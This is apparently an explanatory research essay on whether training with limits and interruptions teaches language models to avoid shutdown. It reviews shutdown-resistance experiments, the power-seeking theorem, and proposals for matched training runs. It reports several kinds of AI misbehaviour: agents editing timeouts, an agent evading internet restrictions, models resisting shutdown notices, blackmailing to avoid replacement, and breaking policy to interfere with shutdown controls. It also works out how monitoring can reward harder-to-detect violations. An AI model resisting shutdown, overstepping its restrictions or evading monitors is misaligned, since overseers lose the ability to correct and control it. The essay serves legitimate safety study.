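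The two experiments also differ in how long the effects of a tight limit lasted. Li and colleagues found that a small initial limit reduced the length and variety of answers even after they raised it. The effect was stronger with tighter limits and longer training, and beyond a certain point the models barely recovered. The Skywork model recovered both length and accuracy. The difference could come from the task, the model or the time spent under the limit, and neither experiment separates these.

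### When every answer hits the limit

A limit can be too tight to teach a model to avoid it. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with a limit of 4,000 tokens and a score of 0 for any answer that ran over. At the start of training, nearly half the prompts had all 16 of their answers score 0, mostly because every answer was too long. Each answer's score then equals the group average, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The model can't learn to finish a problem within the limit until at least one of its attempts does, which is the fourth premise of the general argument.

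Tight limits also distort what the model learns from the prompts that remain. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. Each right answer has an advantage of 1 when 8 of 16 answers are right, but 3.9 when only one is. Under a tight limit, the lone success may simply be the shortest attempt, and the update strongly reinforces everything in it.

Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that cuts make the rewards in a group vary more and so bias the estimated advantages. Their proof assumes bell-shaped noise, which fits scores of 0 and 1 poorly, and it measures bias by comparing a standardized score with an unstandardized one. Their training results are better evidence. With the usual group-based scaling, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers got shorter. When they divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, accuracy began to recover after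 about 100 steps and ended about 3 percentage points higher with a similar number of tokens.

Their complete method also drops prompts on which every answer gets the same score. Without this step, answers settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit and so shorter than they needed to be to avoid it. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this extra brevity to the many easy prompts that the model could answer in very few tokens. With the step, answers shortened quickly and then lengthened again to use the available space.

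### Why a shorter answer is not resistance to shutdown

These experiments support the argument that training can favor avoiding an interruption when the learner's behavior affects it and the learner counts it as a loss. But here training favored stopping sooner, whereas an agent that resisted shutdown would try to keep running. A model that finishes in 5,000 tokens, for example, ends its run 3,000 tokens before an 8K limit would have ended it.

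The model had an incentive to control the length of its answer, but no action in these tasks could change the limit. Training therefore gave it no practice in disabling a control, the behavior that shutdown tests on deployed models check for. Answers that grow toward the limit under masking aren't evidence of resistance either, because more of them are cut off as they get longer.

### Agents with tools

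A language model that works as an agent can do more than write an answer. It can run programs, open files and wait for results, often over many turns, and developers limit these activities too. The agent can influence several kinds of limit:

| What the limit counts | How the agent can influence when it applies |
|---|---|
| Tokens over the whole task | Read fewer files or keep shorter notes |
| Turns | Put several commands into one turn |
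| Time without output | Print something to restart the timer |
| Memory | Delete data or process it in smaller pieces |
| Time on a clock the agent can access | Change the setting or restart the clock |

A one-hour limit set by an outside clock is exogenous, even though the agent can finish more of its work by choosing faster commands. A timer that stops any program after ten minutes without output is behavior-contingent, because a program that prints a line every minute can run indefinitely.

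Most of the actions in the table are ordinary good management. The exceptions are restarting a timer just to stay running and changing its setting, because these defeat a deliberate control. Group-based training can reinforce these two actions if they work. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a slow task. It extends the time limit in three attempts and completes the task for a reward of 1, while the limit interrupts the other 13. If interrupted attempts score 0, each attempt that extended the limit gets an advantage of 2.1. Masking the interrupted attempts but counting them in the average leaves that advantage unchanged. If the trainer also excludes them from the average, the three remaining attempts all have the same score, so their advantage is 0.

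The masking scheme that made cuts more common in the Skywork experiment would therefore remove the reward for tampering in this example, but not reliably. If some attempts finished within the limit but got the wrong answer, attempts that extended the limit would again score above the average. A safer design keeps the timer on a machine that the agent can't reach.

Developers have reported agents that try to move a limit and agents that prepare for one by hurrying. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its automated research system, after hitting a timeout, tried to edit its code to extend the time limit instead of making its experiments run faster. In 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to expect to run out of space for text, even with plenty left. Neither report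 establishes what in training, if anything, produced the behavior. An agent can also edit a timeout just because it treats the timeout as another bug to fix before it can finish the task.

### Halting a whole training job

Developers sometimes stop whole training runs, not just one attempt. On September 20, 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The company stopped that run and then paused all other training of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It already required staff to pause a run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

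OpenAI set out its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes two of them. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

A halt of this kind is behavior-contingent for the model that triggers it, since it would not have happened had the model stayed within its restrictions. For a model in an unrelated run that OpenAI paused as a precaution, the halt is exogenous. In both cases, a learning algorithm changes a model only through the attempts it scores. If the developers discard the unfinished attempts and later resume from a saved copy of the model, no update penalizes the model for the halt, however much reward those attempts might have earned.

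Even scoring every halted attempt 0 might teach the model nothing. If the halt stops all 16 attempts at a task, they all score 0 and have an advantage of 0. If some attempts had already finished and earned a reward, the update favors them, so it favors speed. The update would favor avoiding the halt itself only if it treated the attempts that caused the halt differently from the others, for example by penalizing the one that reached the internet. Such a penalty could teach a model to respect the restriction, but it could also teach it to escape detection.

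Discarding halted attempts doesn't rule out the second lesson, because the attempts that monitoring misses still count. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and an agent that secretly uses the internet earns 1 if nobody notices. Monitoring catches one method of doing this 90% of the time and another 50%, and the trainer discards every attempt it catches. Averaged over all attempts, the first method beats the baseline by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the second by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The update therefore favors the method that is harder to detect, even though halted attempts are never scored. To prevent this, developers would have to find the missed attempts before scoring them or ensure that breaking the restriction doesn't earn more reward.

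## Can shutdown avoidance arise without interruption in training?

The argument about hazard and value lost predicts only which actions the learning updates favor during training. How the trained model responds to an unfamiliar off switch depends on how it generalizes, so it may not avoid interruption in a new situation even if training selected for avoiding it.

Either claim can be true without the other. A cart that has learned to avoid one guard's desk may drive past a guard in another building. Conversely, a language model that was never interrupted in training may read that it is about to be shut down and infer that it won't finish its task. The simple agent in *Enter the Matrix* could not make that inference, and it never disabled its button if nobody had pressed the button during training.

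### Counting the goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that generalization alone can produce shutdown avoidance. In their setting the agent never reaches the shutdown state during training, so no update could have taught it to avoid that state. The argument has five premises:

1. Training gives the agent a goal, which assigns a reward to every state. This goal may differ from the reward the designers used.
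2. The goal fits the training data. In every state the agent visited in training, the action it takes is the best one according to the goal.
3. Every goal that fits is equally likely.
4. The agent reaches a new state where one action certainly shuts it down. No state it can reach from there appeared in training.
5. Rewards are never negative, the agent gives enough weight to the future, and the numbers of states and actions are finite.

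The video game CoinRun shows that more than one goal can fit the same data. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" required the same actions. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Premises 2 and 4 mean that training says nothing about the rewards of the new states. Suppose the cart arrives in a new building, where it can shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there. Shutting down earns its reward once, while a room earns its reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the room's reward. A goal assigns 12 points to one of these four states and 1 point to each of the others:

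| State worth 12 points | Value of shutting down | Value of the best room | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 12 | 10 | Shut down |
| Any one of the three rooms | 1 | 120 | Keep running |

Running is the better choice under three of the four possible goals. If the large reward were 5 points instead of 12, running would be better under all four, because even under the first goal, shutdown would be worth 5 points and a room 10.

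The general proof starts with any goal that favors shutdown and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. The new goal fits the training data equally well but favors staying on. If there are n such states, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favor avoiding shutdown, or 99% when n = 99.

A state counts toward n only if the discounted visits to it add up to more than 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total for a room 30 moves farther away is 0.9³⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.42, so the room doesn't count, but with a factor of 0.99 the total is about 74 and it does. An agent that gives more weight to the future therefore has more goals that favor running.

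The ban on negative rewards matters just as much. If the four states were worth −1, −2, −3 and −4 in any order, the agent would lose at most 4 points by shutting down and at least 10 by staying in a room, so shutdown would be the better choice under every goal.

### Are all those goals equally likely?

Thorstad accepts the proof but rejects the premise that all goals that fit an agent's training are equally likely. That premise implies that nothing the agent learns in training carries over to new states. In Thorstad's example, a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time knows from experience with property and theft not to steal it. Language models also learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned to honor requests may honor an unfamiliar request to shut down.

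Thorstad's objection to this premise is right, and it also applies to the weaker version that the proof needs, in which a goal is as likely as the same goal with its new-state rewards rearranged. CoinRun is evidence against that version. An agent with randomly shuffled rewards for new states would have gone to arbitrary places, but the trained agent ran to the end of the level, which had always coincided with reward. The fraction n/(n + 1) is therefore a poor estimate of how often real models would avoid shutdown.

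But CoinRun also shows that an agent can learn the wrong feature. If developers reward a model for finishing thousands of tasks and never ask it to stop partway, the goals "finish the task" and "do what the user currently wants" both fit its training. The two goals conflict the first time someone tries to shut the model down mid-task. Thorstad acknowledges that models may get too little experience with shutdown requests in training, but notes that the theorem doesn't establish this.

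The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Krakovna and Kramar list equal likelihood as a simplifying assumption they want others to examine. Their conclusion also covers any shutdown, while Thorstad is mainly concerned with shutdowns needed to prevent an existential catastrophe. A model could obey an urgent, well-explained request to shut down to prevent a catastrophe and still ignore an unexplained shutdown notice halfway through a quiz.

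Other work is similarly cautious about what such theorems predict. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls the result analytic rather than experimental and leaves open whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as a cost. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for many goals but proves that this idea often leaves an agent's options unranked. He expects it to predict behavior better when an agent has a chance at near-absolute power.

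### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested thirteen leading language models on a list of math problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

According to Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of attempts. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of attempts when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

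The models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested whether this conflict explained the behavior. They built a similar environment, ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition, and counted how often it complied immediately:

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
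|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes before the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the notice comes after the task is done | 100% |

The clear instructions also included how to comply, because the model sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently trying to comply. They worked equally well on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 attempts with each.

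Gemini complied in 7% of attempts, but it did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any other next step as noncompliance, including trying to submit answers early. In a third of these attempts, the model's written reasoning considered whether the notice was part of the puzzle. Among the failures that remained after the advance instruction, the share rose to 89%.

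The last row of the table fits the idea of value lost. Once the model has submitted its answers, its task is finished, so shutdown can't make it do worse on the task. This explanation requires that the model pursue assigned tasks, but not that developers interrupted it in training.

The experiments can't rule out a weak preference for staying on. Zero failures in 1,000 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade's clarified instructions also worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, even in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's own environment. The results depend too much on small differences in wording for this test to measure a weak preference.

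In the discussion below the post, one reader objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the behavior that worries safety researchers. A model could conclude anew in each conversation that staying on is useful, without any lasting desire to survive. Someone replied that the difference still matters, because developers can override a goal that comes from instructions by giving better instructions. They disagree about whether such instructions will cover enough situations as models take on longer tasks.

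Ambiguity explains some other evidence less well. Anthropic's researchers placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them, and most of the models used blackmail. Most still did so when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same goals as they did. But the scenario left few other ways to prevent the replacement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates this work and a study of models that resist retraining as weakly positive evidence for self-preservation. It concludes that such conspicuous setups can't yet separate self-preservation as a strategy from simpler reactions to the scenario.

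### Less dramatic tests

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used more ordinary office and computing work. Each of its seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke policy. In one task, the agent had to submit an analysis before its virtual machine was retired. In another, it had to save a training run before a cost-control system ended the run. In both, the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown controls. Other tasks tested related behavior, such as taking another team's budget.

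Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. The reported differences between conditions imply that 18 of these came from conditions where policy allowed the shortcut. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro together accounted for 57 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate from 4 in 210 attempts to 37 in 210. Telling the model that success was critical had no effect. When policy allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points. The models therefore responded to whether the shortcut helped, as the incentive argument predicts, although these tests involved no retraining.

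In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 attempts when the official procedure was blocked. Adding either a reminder to report obstacles or an approved way to record them cut this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, but instructions again made a large difference. Most of the tasks did not involve shutdown, so the overall rate does not measure shutdown resistance.

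### Self-preservation from text alone

A model can also learn to argue for its own survival by imitating text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce example answers, without rewards or episodes that could be interrupted.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,362 single answers to questions such as "Are you alive?" OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the answers according to a set of principles that made continued operation a central value. The answers argued that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The principles also called for honesty about the model's conflict of interest and left the final decision to people.

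The researchers then tested the model in 36 new scenarios involving events such as shutdown, replacement and migration to another system. Another model talked with it for up to eight turns and scored its self-preservation from 1 to 10. The behavior carried over from single answers to these longer conversations. In one scenario, the model was a university help-desk assistant, and the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The model kept recommending that the university leave it running, and it received a score of 8. It did not deceive the user or refuse to shut down.

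The effect was strongest when the training answers gave explicit first-person reasons for continuing. In a weaker version, another model rewrote the answers to remove the personal stake, but they still recommended continued operation on practical grounds. The comparison therefore shows that stronger arguments for survival had a stronger effect. Because both versions gave reasons, it doesn't show how much reasons add to examples without them.

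Training on text can also reduce self-interested behavior. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, misbehaved in about 40% to 46% of fictional scenarios that tested for self-interested murder and exfiltration. Fine-tuning on answers written from a philosophy of impermanence, mixed with the model's own ordinary answers, reduced this to 4%. Such changes may not last. In a separate test of a model fine-tuned on similar answers, further training on harmless text undid up to 88% of the improvement, compared with 39% for a model that had first trained on documents about the philosophy.

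de la Fuente and Conmy chose their training text to produce self-preservation, so their experiment shows that text can do this, not that ordinary training data does.

### When a means becomes an end

A model might also come to value staying on for its own sake because people value it as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, trace this mistake to reward functions learned from human choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and care about her health. A method that assumes choices reflect only immediate enjoyment will reward eating vegetables for its own sake, even if Alice eats them only for her health.

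Their main example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, which is worth 0 points and takes a long time to leave. It then reaches a useful intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step, and from there the goal, which is worth M points. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1. Staying there appears to earn 1 point per step, while completing the cycle appears to earn only about 0.21 (21/102). The agent therefore stays there forever and actually loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can cause the same failure if the goal is valuable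 enough and hard enough to revisit.

Staying in operation could be such an intermediate state. A person comparing two recordings may prefer the one in which the agent is still working, because that agent will probably finish the job. The learned reward could then include a bonus for staying in operation.

A constant bonus per step in the learned reward would favor avoiding interruption during training only if the agent could affect how long it runs. Even if it couldn't, the bonus could matter if the agent plans using the learned reward after training, or if the reward also favors answers that defend continued operation. The theorems show how the reward can go wrong, but not how often this makes language models resist shutdown.

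### Matched training runs

Comparisons between existing models can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in too many ways. For example, a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, cited in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026), found that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. That training could have changed their goals, how they speak, or both.

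*Enter the Matrix* comes closer because it compared similar agents trained with and without interruptions. But it had no group that was interrupted equally often and could not influence the interruptions. A 2026 experiment by Cullen and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, changed the reward instead. They trained agents in small grids, where pressing a button lengthened the episode, to choose short and long episodes about equally often. The agents still collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. This shows that a reward can remove a preference for running longer, but it does not show whether contingent interruptions create a preference that carries over to new situations.

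A direct test would train copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the same rewards, in three groups:

| Group | Interruptions during training |
|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | None |
| Exogenous | At steps copied from paired attempts in the contingent group |
| Contingent | Triggered by actions that the agent can avoid |

Copying the steps keeps the schedules similar even as the contingent group learns to avoid interruptions. In both interrupted groups, an interruption should be recorded as a termination, so that the model loses future reward. The triggers should also vary from task to task, because if using one tool always triggered the interruption, the model might learn to avoid only that tool.

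All three groups would then take the same shutdown tests, which none of them had seen in training. The tests should include clear and ambiguous instructions, and finished and unfinished tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, which could help supply varied cases.

If only the contingent group became more likely to avoid shutdown, this would be strong evidence that its learned avoidance of interruption had carried over. An equal rise in all three groups would suggest that the models had generalized from the tasks or rewards they shared. If no group changed, any avoidance would probably come from earlier training. Researchers could test the effect of text by first fine-tuning half of each group on answers that defend continued operation. They could test whether the models had come to value a means for its own sake by comparing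 a reward based only on finished work with one learned from people's choices.

Distinguishing a 5% avoidance rate from a 10% rate would take about 430 independent test attempts per group. Each group would also need several separate training runs, to rule out chance differences between models. Researchers should repeat the tests after further ordinary training to see whether any differences between the groups fade.
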